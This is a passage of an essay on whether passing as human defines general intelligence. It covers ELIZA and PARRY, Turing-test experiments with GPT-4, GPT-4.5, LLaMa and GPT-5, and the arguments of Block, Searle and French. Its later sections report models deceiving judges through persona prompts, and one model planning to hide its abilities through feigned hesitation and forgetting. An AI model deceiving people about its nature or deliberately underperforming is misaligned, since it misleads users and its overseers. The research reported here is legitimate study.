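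Others were less impressed. Jeff Barnett, a programmer who worked with a copy of ELIZA at another institution, recalls in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* that therapists telephoned offering to improve the program after *Playboy* wrote about it. Then two psychology professors came to see it. They laughed and kept saying it was perfect, and one of them eventually explained that it was perfect for showing students how not to do this kind of therapy.

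The psychiatrists' enthusiasm is weak evidence about what they thought ELIZA understood. A psychiatrist may recommend a questionnaire or workbook because filling it in helps patients, without believing that it understands them. Colby's plan required a program that helped patients, and a program might do that without understanding anything. A clinical trial would have been needed to test whether it helped them, since a plausible conversation could not show this.

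The most systematic work of the decade took place at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the psychiatrists Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton studied two-party conversation using ELIZA with a slightly altered script named YapYap. When two people talk, each adapts to the other, so it is hard to tell who is responsible for a change in the conversation. The researchers replaced one of the two with a program whose rules they could fix, so any differences between subjects' conversations had to come from the subjects. In an exchange from their 1967 paper, a subject types about having been very depressed and says the feelings usually start on going to work, and the program mostly asks the subject to say more.

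As Shrager notes, these researchers were not explicitly studying how people interpret a computer's replies, but the subject came up anyway. They complained that the plausible conversations often led to "disputes over the alleged intelligence of the computer", which distracted people from what the machine could contribute to research. Their design required a partner that behaved the same way every time, which a simple program does better than a person can, so the program did not need to be intelligent.

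The published conversation, which has probably shaped ELIZA's reputation more than anything else, is not a raw record either. Berry and Ciston found an archived version from March 1965 in which the woman says "He's right. I am unhappy" and hopes to get along with her father. In the 1966 paper she says "It's true" and hopes to get along with her mother, who does not appear in the archived version. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* calls the conversation "almost certainly constructed for the paper", or at least heavily cleaned up from a real one. The only transcripts its author knows of in which real people talk to the original program come from the hospital's experiments and were found in the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel.

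The editing does not affect what the conversation shows about the program, because readers can check the replies against the printed script. For example, the reply to "You are not very aggressive" uses the first reassembly rule for its pattern, and the reply to "You are afraid of me", a little later, uses the second, which is the order the script specifies. But the conversation can't show how well ELIZA usually did with people who had not rehearsed. Pruijt describes the evidence about its effect on users as anecdotal, which seems right. The anecdotes show that a simple program could sometimes give people a sense of being understood, but not how often this happened or how long it lasted. Hardly any of them involve people who took the program for a human.

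### Continuing a conversation and drawing conclusions

Before he wrote ELIZA, Weizenbaum already doubted that programs should be judged by the impression they make. In a 1962 article, *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent*, he discussed a program that played the board game gomoku by a simple strategy and gave "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". In the article's sarcastic opening, which Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that anyone who writes an artificially intelligent program sets out to fool some observers for some time. The measure of success is the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they take to catch on.

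By this measure, a program that fools 30 per cent of observers for five minutes scores the same as one that fools 15 per cent for ten, whatever else either program can do. Weizenbaum also joked that the programs with the highest IQs would be those so complicated, or so badly documented, that their own programmers no longer understood them. The joke is an objection to any use of imitation as a measure of ability, because a programmer can raise the score by making the program harder to understand.

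In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum argued that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can "draw valid conclusions" from what they hear, not whether they can continue a conversation. He gave the example of a man who says he is not married and later speaks of his wife. A better program than ELIZA should tentatively infer that the man is widowed or divorced, while allowing that he might just be confused.

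ELIZA can't use what a user has told it to answer a later question, because it keeps nothing from the conversation except the few replies on its memory list. Suppose a patient types "My father died when I was six" and later asks whether her father is alive. The second message contains "my" and a word for a family member, so DOCTOR might print "Tell me more about your family", although she has already given it the answer. Even if the first message is still on the memory list, no rule connects the two. A patient who thinks she is talking to a therapist may still find the reply natural and continue without noticing the failure.

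Weizenbaum wrote that a chief aim in using ELIZA so far had been to hide its lack of understanding, and he thought this was the main thing to change. A program that is supposed to learn from its users has to reveal its misunderstandings, since people can only correct the ones they notice. By 1967 he had written a new program, also named ELIZA, that could calculate and store the results. He also wrote a script designed to reveal misunderstandings.

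In Weizenbaum's published demonstration, the user first types that the area of a circle is pi times the radius squared, the area of a sphere is pi times the diameter squared, and the diameter of an object is twice its radius. The user then types that the radius of a ball is 10 and asks for the ball's area, without having typed anything that connects the word "ball" with these rules. The program prints that it is consistent to assume a ball is a circle, followed by a prompt to confirm whether to go on. The user types "no". The program then prints the assumption that a ball is a sphere and an object, and the user types "yes".

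The program needs both assumptions because the rule for spheres uses the diameter, while the user has given only the radius. If the ball is an object, its diameter is twice 10, or 20. If it is also a sphere, its area is pi times 20 squared, and the program prints 1256.6359. When the user next asks for the diameter of the ball, the program answers 20 without asking anything further, because it has stored what it learned. Later the user introduces a globe and states at the start that a globe is a sphere and a sphere is an object, so the program calculates the area without asking any questions.

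The program passes Weizenbaum's test on a small scale, because it reaches a conclusion that nobody typed in and its questions identify any missing information. Its conclusions depend on what the user types, so a wrong rule for the area of a sphere would produce a wrong area. The reasoning could still be valid, though, and a pupil with a misprinted textbook would make the same mistake.

The new program was a much less convincing conversationalist. Its geometry script had about a dozen keywords, five of which appear in Weizenbaum's example sentence, "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means". He thought DOCTOR could perhaps cope with that sentence, whereas the new program would reply that it didn't understand. That reply is correct for a calculator, though it would be a poor one from a therapist. The new program also asked whether it was consistent to assume that a ball was a circle,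 which no ordinary person would ask. A judge looking for the human would therefore probably have preferred DOCTOR, although the new program could do more with what it was told.

It can be hard to tell whether a program or the writer of its script has drawn a conclusion. The 1967 paper also includes a conversation based on a teaching script by Edwin Taylor, of MIT's Education Research Center. A student has to explain how to synchronise a clock in New York with one in San Francisco, and proposes sending light signals in both directions from a point halfway between them, leaving at the same time. The program prints "Aha, I've got you", followed by a question about how the student can assume a "same time" for the two signals when the task is to say what "same time" means for distant clocks. Taylor had presumably written this objection into the script for students who gave that answer. To show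 what the program itself can infer, Weizenbaum's test therefore needs material that the script's writer did not anticipate.

Weizenbaum did not think his test was final either. He held that no test of understanding is absolutely reliable, and that nobody fully understands anyone else, since that would require sharing their whole life. People understand one another well enough for some purpose, and he wanted to judge machines in the same way. By that standard, he was willing to say that the geometry program understood what it was told. Many readers would find this too generous, but the claim is easy to check, because the program's purpose was to calculate areas and lengths, and its answers are right or wrong whatever the user feels about the conversation.

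### Were the users deluded?

Harold Garfinkel thought Weizenbaum had misdescribed the people who found ELIZA's replies meaningful. Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies how people make sense of one another in everyday life. He and the researchers from Massachusetts General Hospital worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, and he worked with a similar program, LYRIC, at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1969. He did not publish this research, but Eisenmann and colleagues reconstructed it from his archive.

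Garfinkel had been running an experiment of this kind, without a computer, since 1946. In a version from the late 1950s, he told participants that they were helping to explore an alternative to psychotherapy. They used a microphone to ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem. They switched the microphone off after each answer and said what they made of it. The counsellor's answers were random, but participants found advice in them and often said that they saw at a glance what the counsellor meant. When an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out what he "had in mind". They tended to be satisfied with the conversation, which Garfinkel connected with the work they had put into it.

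Garfinkel explained ELIZA in the same way. In ordinary conversation, people assume that the other party is competent and is replying to what they have just said, until something goes badly wrong. They let small oddities pass, expecting later remarks to clear them up. ELIZA's users did the same. The program supplied what Garfinkel called "one half" of the exchange, which he compared to a violin part that makes sense only when the second violinist joins in. On this view, the users were exercising an ordinary social skill that conversation depends on, and were not deluded.

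To make the skill visible, Garfinkel tried to make conversations fail. In one session with LYRIC he typed almost nothing except hesitations. After "Well" and a row of dots, the program printed that it understood perfectly and wanted to hear more. After "Um", it printed a question about whether he had always felt that way. It ended by printing that its opinion wasn't important, followed by "Machine down". His student William Korn typed the words of a Beatles song into the program. These sessions show how much the program relied on a cooperative user. They are weaker evidence of how other users reacted, because there were only fifteen sessions and the user in the published example was Garfinkel, who was deliberately disrupting the conversation.

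Garfinkel's account of what users were doing is more convincing than calling them delusional. It explains why people who knew how computers worked could respond to ELIZA in much the same way as people who didn't. Shrager similarly concludes that the illusion comes from the normal process of interpretation, not from a mental malfunction. Weizenbaum was close to this view in the 1960s, when he wrote that the knowledge and insight people attributed to ELIZA were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation", and that the sense of being understood may be illusory between people too. He first wrote of delusion in his 1976 book.

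The users could still have been wrong about the program. The participants in the yes–no experiment used normal methods and came to believe, falsely, that the counsellor had something in mind. Eisenmann and colleagues would resist this description, because ethnomethodologists study how people establish that something is intelligent, or that someone is a witch, without judging whether they are correct. That is reasonable for a sociologist, but anyone defining AGI has to make that judgement, because a definition must specify which systems have the ability in question.

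Garfinkel's findings count against imitation criteria more heavily than Weizenbaum's do. A tester could choose better judges if only gullible or confused people found meaning in ELIZA's replies. But if everyone who converses supplies part of the meaning, a judge's sense that a conversation went well partly reflects what the judge contributed, however carefully the judges are selected. A suspicious judge who sets traps will supply less of the meaning, as Garfinkel's sessions with LYRIC demonstrate, but Weizenbaum's secretary had no reason to set traps, and neither do most people who use a program to get help.

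Users may also make the opposite mistake and deny a program abilities that it has. Weizenbaum opened the 1966 paper with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". He wrote that a program may dazzle even an experienced observer, but once someone explains its workings in plain language, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He had credited a similar observation to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky in the 1962 article, and Turing had noticed the same reaction.

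Weizenbaum wanted readers to demote ELIZA to a curiosity once they knew how it worked, and said that few programs had ever needed this more. The demotion is fair, but only because of what the explanation contains. From it we can predict that the program will treat "hate" and "varnish" alike and that it can't use what a patient said five minutes earlier, and anyone can confirm this at the keyboard. If having an explanation were enough to rule out intelligence, a complete account of the human brain would show that people aren't intelligent either. The 1967 program is almost as easy to explain, down to the step where it doubles the radius of the ball, and explaining it doesn't make the area it prints any less correct.

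## What happens when machines take the test?

Weizenbaum sketched controlled experiments to test whether people would take ELIZA for a human, but he never ran them. Kenneth Colby, the Stanford psychiatrist who wanted to use conversation programs with patients, tested his own program in the early 1970s. Much larger tests followed in the 2020s with large language models, which learn to produce text from statistical patterns in huge amounts of writing. Several of these models now pass a standard version of the Turing test if their instructions describe the sort of person to imitate.

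### PARRY and the Loebner Prize

Colby's program, PARRY, simulated a patient with paranoia. It searched each message for phrases it could classify as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a number labelled "anger", a threat raised "fear", and either one raised "mistrust". It then picked a ready-made reply from a list that suited the current levels.

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972), eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one was a program. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer model, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, about what guessing would produce. Colby and Hilf then asked 100 computer scientists, who also did about as well as chance, with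 32 of the 67 who replied answering correctly.

These judges could only read the interviews, though, and the interviewers had not been trying to catch a machine, because Colby had deliberately not told them about the computer. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) explain in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* that judges who know about the computer try to expose it and neglect the questions about paranoia. Withholding this information made sense for testing a model of paranoia, but it removed the hostile questioning that makes Turing's game difficult. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

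Playing a patient gave PARRY an excuse for its failures, much as playing a therapist did for ELIZA. Three clinicians who interviewed early versions noticed that the program misunderstood what they typed and gave irrelevant replies, but they took these failures as symptoms and diagnosed brain damage.

In 1990 Hugh Loebner launched an annual contest for the most human-like program. The organisers of the first competition knew that no program could cope with Turing's game, so they restricted the conversations. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Each year's prize went to the entry that judges found hardest to tell from a person, even if all the entries were poor, so a programmer could win by improving the disguise. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes a successful program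 that posed as a teenage castaway using the internet to call for rescue. The organisers had to regulate typing speeds, because judges could otherwise have recognised programs by how fast they typed.

The same kind of disguise worked at a different contest in 2014, where a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor grammar and gaps in knowledge. Some people announced that it had passed the Turing test because it had exceeded the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. The Loebner contest ended around 2020 without awarding its grand prize.

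### GPT-4 and a single judge

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023; formally published in 2024) reports a public test run on a website. A judge chatted for up to five minutes with one partner, called the witness, and then decided whether it was a human or a program. This two-party version is simpler than Turing's game because the judge never compares a human and a machine side by side. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730 games.

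Judges decided that the most successful version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was human in 49.7 per cent of its games, compared with 66 per cent for real humans. ELIZA, running the DOCTOR script, scored 22 per cent, slightly more than the 20 per cent for the best version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

The versions of GPT-4 differed mainly in their prompt, the written instructions given to a model before the conversation starts. With the least successful prompt, GPT-4 passed in only 6 per cent of games, although it played just 18 with that prompt. The most successful prompt described someone young and "kind of sassy" who types mostly in lower case, isn't very knowledgeable and is bad at maths. Telling the model to make more spelling mistakes generally raised its success rate. Turing had expected that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and the most successful prompt extended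 this idea to typing style and general knowledge.

Whether GPT-4's 49.7 per cent is a pass depends on the pass mark, and Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous. They doubted that 30 per cent was an appropriate mark. Fifty per cent is more conventional, but a witness that typed nothing could reach it, since the judge would have to guess. Matching the human score of 66 per cent is a stricter standard, and GPT-4 fell well short of it, but that comparison may be unfair because the machine has to deceive the judge while the human only has to be honest.

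The judges' reasons are more informative than the pass rate. About 35 per cent concerned linguistic style, such as spelling or excessive formality, and 27 per cent concerned social and emotional traits, such as humour or a lack of personality. Few concerned knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen suggest that the models may already have been clever enough that judges had to look elsewhere for differences, or that people may notice manners more than intelligence. Either way, the scores mostly reflect something other than the range of tasks a system can do.

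The study's volunteers had no incentive to play well, and some of the humans amused themselves by pretending to be machines. A controlled follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), gave similar results. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real humans 67 per cent. With undergraduates as participants, the newer GPT-4o scored 77 per cent using the same prompt, and humans scored 71 per cent.

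### A human and a machine side by side

The three-party version should be harder for the machine, because the judge can compare its replies with a real person's. Judges in earlier three-party tests had identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) reported very different results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

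The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each judge saw a split screen, with a human on one side and a program on the other, and questioned both for up to five minutes before deciding which was human. Everyone played four rounds as judge and four as the human witness. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

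GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each took the test with two kinds of prompt. The minimal prompt contained the rules, recent news and an instruction to pass a Turing test by convincing the judge that the model was human. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The controls were ELIZA and GPT-4o, which received only the minimal prompt. If judges had failed to identify even ELIZA as a machine, a model's success would have shown only that the judges weren't paying attention.

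The table gives the percentage of games in which judges chose the program as the human. A judge who guessed at random would choose the program half the time.

| Program | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28 | 42 | 36 |
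| ELIZA | None | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both groups. LLaMa did so only with the Prolific participants, but its 45 per cent with the undergraduates was not significantly worse than chance. Both models therefore passed by the usual standard that judges can't reliably pick out the human.

In a further experiment, 205 Prolific participants had to continue for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used its successor, GPT-5, again with the persona prompt. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

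Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73 per cent of the time. They would have been right 73 per cent of the time if they had reversed every choice, so in one sense they could tell the two apart. Jones and Bergen explain that a program can be more convincing than a person because the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI. Real people don't always do either. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

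### The same model with different instructions

Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 36 per cent of the time without a persona, and 73 per cent of the time when its prompt told it to play a character and use slang. These instructions did not add to its knowledge of mathematics or law. If anything, a model playing an ordinary teenager displays less of its knowledge. A measure of general intelligence should not double because of such a change in the prompt.

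Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs some programming or instruction, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is a good reply to the objection that the models didn't really pass. But in making it, they concede that a pass belongs to a model together with its instructions, so the test can't measure the model's intelligence apart from them.

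Their other defence is that a machine cannot win by superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This is less convincing, because a trick can beat real people if it exploits judges' mistaken expectations of people. Jones and Bergen's own explanation of the 73 per cent allows for this.

A model's failure with the minimal prompt might still reveal a missing ability. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. A later experiment in Finland makes this doubtful for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their Turing test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write a prompt for the machine player. They added only a target length for each answer, and the model passed. It had written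 that the aim is "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be credible as an ordinary person, and it planned to seem less capable through small hesitations, evasive answers and forgotten details. The model could evidently work out how to seem human when asked to plan for it.

### Did GPT-4o really do no better than ELIZA?

GPT-4o can translate a contract, summarise it and write working code. ELIZA rearranges its user's sentences by fixed rules. Yet judges chose GPT-4o as the human in 21 per cent of games and ELIZA in 23 per cent.

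GPT-4o won 27 of its 125 games and ELIZA won 31 of 133, a difference that is not statistically significant. The experiment therefore found no advantage for GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that ELIZA was better. Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt wasn't significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The evidence is less clear when the two groups are combined, because GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games. If we treat the games as independent, chance would produce a gap that large between GPT-4.5 and ELIZA only about 3 per cent of the time.

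GPT-4o got its low score in the three-party test, where it played without a persona. When it had one, in the two-party follow-up with undergraduates, it scored 77 per cent. The two formats are too different to compare directly, but GPT-4.5's results with and without a persona suggest that GPT-4o would have done much better in the three-party test with one.

The judges were right about both programs, since neither is human, so the test worked as a way of detecting humans. As a measure of ability, however, it gave nearly the same score to two systems whose abilities are extremely far apart. The two also failed in different ways. A language model without a persona tends to give itself away by being helpful and wordy, and ELIZA is neither. Many of the judges who chose ELIZA did so because it didn't match their idea of an AI, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". In the earlier study,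 some had thought it "too bad" to be a current model. These judges took ELIZA's incompetence as a sign that it was human, whereas its users in the 1960s had credited it with understanding.

### Would a longer test with expert judges be better?

A five-minute conversation with a psychology student is a weak test. In the three-party study, most judges made small talk, and only 12 per cent tested knowledge and reasoning. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding, and that researchers could recruit experts in AI or psychology as judges and pay them for correct answers.

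The best-known plan for a harder test comes from a bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In 2002 Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side, with $20,000 at stake, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The rules, in *A wager on the Turing test* on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, require three human judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours each, 24 hours in total. Kurzweil did not claim victory after Eugene Goostman's success in 2014. He found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

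No experiment has yet come close to those conditions, but several have made the test longer or harder. The 15-minute results suggest that extra time helps judges a little. With Prolific participants, LLaMa scored 65 per cent in the five-minute games and 56 per cent in the 15-minute ones, while ELIZA's score fell from 27 to 17 per cent. LLaMa still passed, and its drop could be due to chance.

The Finnish test had no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. It was much less searching than those times suggest, because judges asked about five questions each and had to answer another judge's questions meanwhile. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, this result is consistent with judges being able to identify the human about two times in three. The test also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to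 check whether the judges could catch a poor imitation.

The judges' mistakes in Finland are more revealing. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language and is probably scarce in the text models learn from. Many judges reasoned similarly and took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Of the 23 judgements for which they gave this reason, 2 were correct, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. The judges were experts on Finnish but had outdated beliefs about what language models could do.

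Other kinds of expertise have had mixed results. In the two-party study, people who knew more about language models were better at identifying them, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect in the three-party experiments. The undergraduates, who could ask about campus slang and lunch spots, were harder to mislead than the Prolific participants. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers would be good at identifying the machine, but they would do so because it had never climbed, which is also true of most people.

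Some newer tests are harder because they require a more exact imitation. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "Personal Imitation Game", in which the impersonator has to pass as one particular person to a judge who knows that person. The players discuss a problem such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers built a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that author's messages. Judges chose the system over friends imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so they show little about how good the system is. The game is clearly harder than Turing's, but the extra difficulty has nothing to do with generality, since even a brilliant stranger would almost certainly lose.

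Adding speech also makes the test harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues correctly identified 84 per cent of those between a human and a machine. Turing had chosen typed messages so that a voice would not give a player away. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes another variation, in which 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, each acting as both judge and witness. The humans' replies were still often recognisable, but some of the models passed for people.

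A longer interview could still reveal something about general ability, depending on how the judge uses the time. Suppose a judge invents a card game, spends twenty minutes teaching it to both witnesses, and then plays a few hands with each. A machine that couldn't learn the game would probably fail the test, and that would be a fair result. The judge would identify ELIZA and PARRY as machines at once. If the judge set many such tasks in different subjects, a machine would have to be quite versatile to pass, and passing would be much better evidence of general intelligence than getting through five minutes of small talk.

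But the same judge could ask both witnesses to summarise a forty-page contract in one minute. The human can't do it, so the machine has to pretend it can't either. In the three-party study, judges were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something an AI would know. More skilful judges would use this clue more often, and a machine with wider knowledge would have more to hide. So a harder test of this kind rewards ability only up to the level of the human witnesses, and a machine has to hide any ability above that level to pass.

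The judge can also ignore ability and ask about childhood memories or the latest campus slang. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. Earlier research of this kind found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, struggled to pass as majority Finns, which is not evidence that they lacked general intelligence.

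A longer test with better judges measures generality only as far as the judges set varied tasks and care about how well the witnesses do them. The card game would be just as informative if the judge knew from the start which player was the machine. The human player would then serve only as a baseline for human performance, and the machine would not need to hide how quickly it can read a contract.

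## Why is passing as human neither sufficient nor necessary for general intelligence?

Philosophers and AI researchers have raised objections to the Turing test that would apply however good the judges were. A defender of the test could blame its poor results so far on short games and on judges who made small talk, but that would not answer these objections. Passing the test is sufficient for general intelligence if every machine that passes has it, and necessary if every machine that has it would pass. Both must be true if AGI is defined as passing for human.

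### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle hold a dictionary with a ready-made response to every possible input. Such a machine would meet Turing's criterion without doing anything we would ordinarily call thinking. The philosopher Ned Block developed this remark into a detailed argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

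Block first improved the Turing test by removing the judge, since one judge might reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style and another might be fooled by a program like ELIZA. In his version, a machine has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He assumed for the sake of argument that we can define "sensibly" without mentioning intelligence.

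Block then imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one party replies sensibly throughout. To give the replies a definite personality, the programmers might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for the rest of the hour.

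Unlike ELIZA, Block's machine could answer a question about something the person typed much earlier, because the programmers wrote a reply for a conversation with exactly those earlier sentences. It would therefore also pass Weizenbaum's test of drawing valid conclusions, even though it only compares typed sentences with a list. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies is the programmers' own. If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation.

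Block rejects the objection that programmers are responsible for everything a machine does. He argues that they could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems. Whatever it then worked out would be its own achievement, just as our intelligence is ours even if we owe it to our parents.

Block also gives the example of a human, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Both grandmasters face brilliant play from someone who may know little more than the rules. We could expose Jones by making him play only one of them. Isolating Block's machine from its programmers wouldn't expose it in the same way, because they finished their work before the conversation started.

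### How large would the table be?

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰, possible strings of 200 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if every atom could store one string, only one string in every 10⁷²⁰ would fit. Most of these strings are nonsense, but even if only one in 10⁶⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁰⁰ would remain, still far more than the number of atoms. Block estimated that an hour's conversation of 100 sentences would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, even after excluding meaningless sentences.

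A machine could store less by keeping only one reply to each message at each point in the conversation, but it would still need a reply to anything the judge might type. If 100 of the 200 words are the judge's, there are up to 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

Nobody will ever build such a machine, but Block replies that his argument only requires it to be logically possible. If intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly, then an unintelligent machine with that capacity is a contradiction, like a four-sided triangle. But we can describe Block's machine without contradicting ourselves, so the definition is wrong.

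As Copeland noted, this refutes a definition but not Turing's claim about real machines. If anything, the numbers support that claim, because a real machine that replies sensibly to whatever people type can't have stored all its replies and must work most of them out.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a good enough behavioural test would detect this. It is hard to say what behaviour would reveal it, since the programmers could have written a sensible reply to any question we think of. The machine might fail a question about this week's news, which the programmers couldn't have foreseen. But Block points out that an intelligent person may not know the news either, and that the programmers could have the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe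 who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.

Block also notes that a machine wouldn't have to converse perfectly to do as well as people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. A much smaller store of conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might be enough, which is a more practical worry than the complete table. Conversations about the weather and weekend plans are a minute fraction of the 10⁸⁰⁰, and many judges ask about little else. Almanac, the imaginary system that passes forty professional examinations by adapting stored answers, works in much the same way and would fit in a real computer. So a pass may be weak evidence of intelligence when the builders can guess what the judges will ask.

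### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment is probably the most famous objection to judging machines by their conversation. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes, which are excellent answers. The people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, so running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics commonly reply that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

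Whether or not Searle is right, the room answers the questions. It could explain a contract as well as a native speaker could, and Searle gives no reason to expect it to fail at any other written task. His argument therefore concerns whether the room understands what it is doing, which matters if we want to know whether it has a mind. A capability criterion for AGI is meant to leave open whether a system understands.

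### Questions that detect a human upbringing

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) accepts that any machine that passed a proper Turing test would be intelligent. But he argues that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass, so the test detects only human intelligence.

People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread". French suggests that a judge could measure such reaction times in a group of people the day before the test. The judge would then give both players the same task and decide that the player whose times were closer to the group's average was the human. A machine would fail unless it had acquired the same network of associations as people.

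A critic might say that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, so French's judge tries a more ordinary-looking question. The judge asks the players to rate invented words from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. The players can't look up the answers because the words don't exist. French expects most people in his culture to find "Flugblogs" awful and "Flugly" rather cute. He thinks that "Flugblogs" reminds people of "blob" and "bog", whereas "Flugly" reminds them of "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. He calls such questions "subcognitive" because the answers depend on associations that people aren't conscious of.

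Everyday words raise the same problem, so banning these questions wouldn't solve it. French's judge could ask how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. Anyone who played in piles of autumn leaves as a child would say they work to some extent, although hiding isn't part of any definition of a leaf. The body affects the answers too. French imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would think differently about bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways, and a patient judge could discover this from its typed answers alone.

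French compares the Turing test with a test for flight on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flying is, so they decide to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and albatrosses. The philosophers admit that failure proves nothing, which was also Turing's position. Passing their test is sufficient for flight, but nearly everything that flies would fail it.

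French's prediction that computers would fail is less secure than his conclusion that passing isn't necessary for intelligence, because human writing contains many traces of the associations he describes. In 2001 Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could find human-like answers to subcognitive questions by counting how often words occurred together in 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* replies that the program couldn't handle even simple ones, because it ignored context and how the words were related. Today's language models learn far more from text than which words occur together, and some have passed 15-minute Turing tests. But the judges in those tests hadn't polled other people beforehand, as French's judge does, so his prediction about a rigorous test hasn't had a proper trial.

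Suppose, though, that a language model did rate teddy-bear names exactly as an English speaker would. It would have learned something about English speakers. A model that had not learned this might be just as good at designing bridges, and the test would wrongly reject it.

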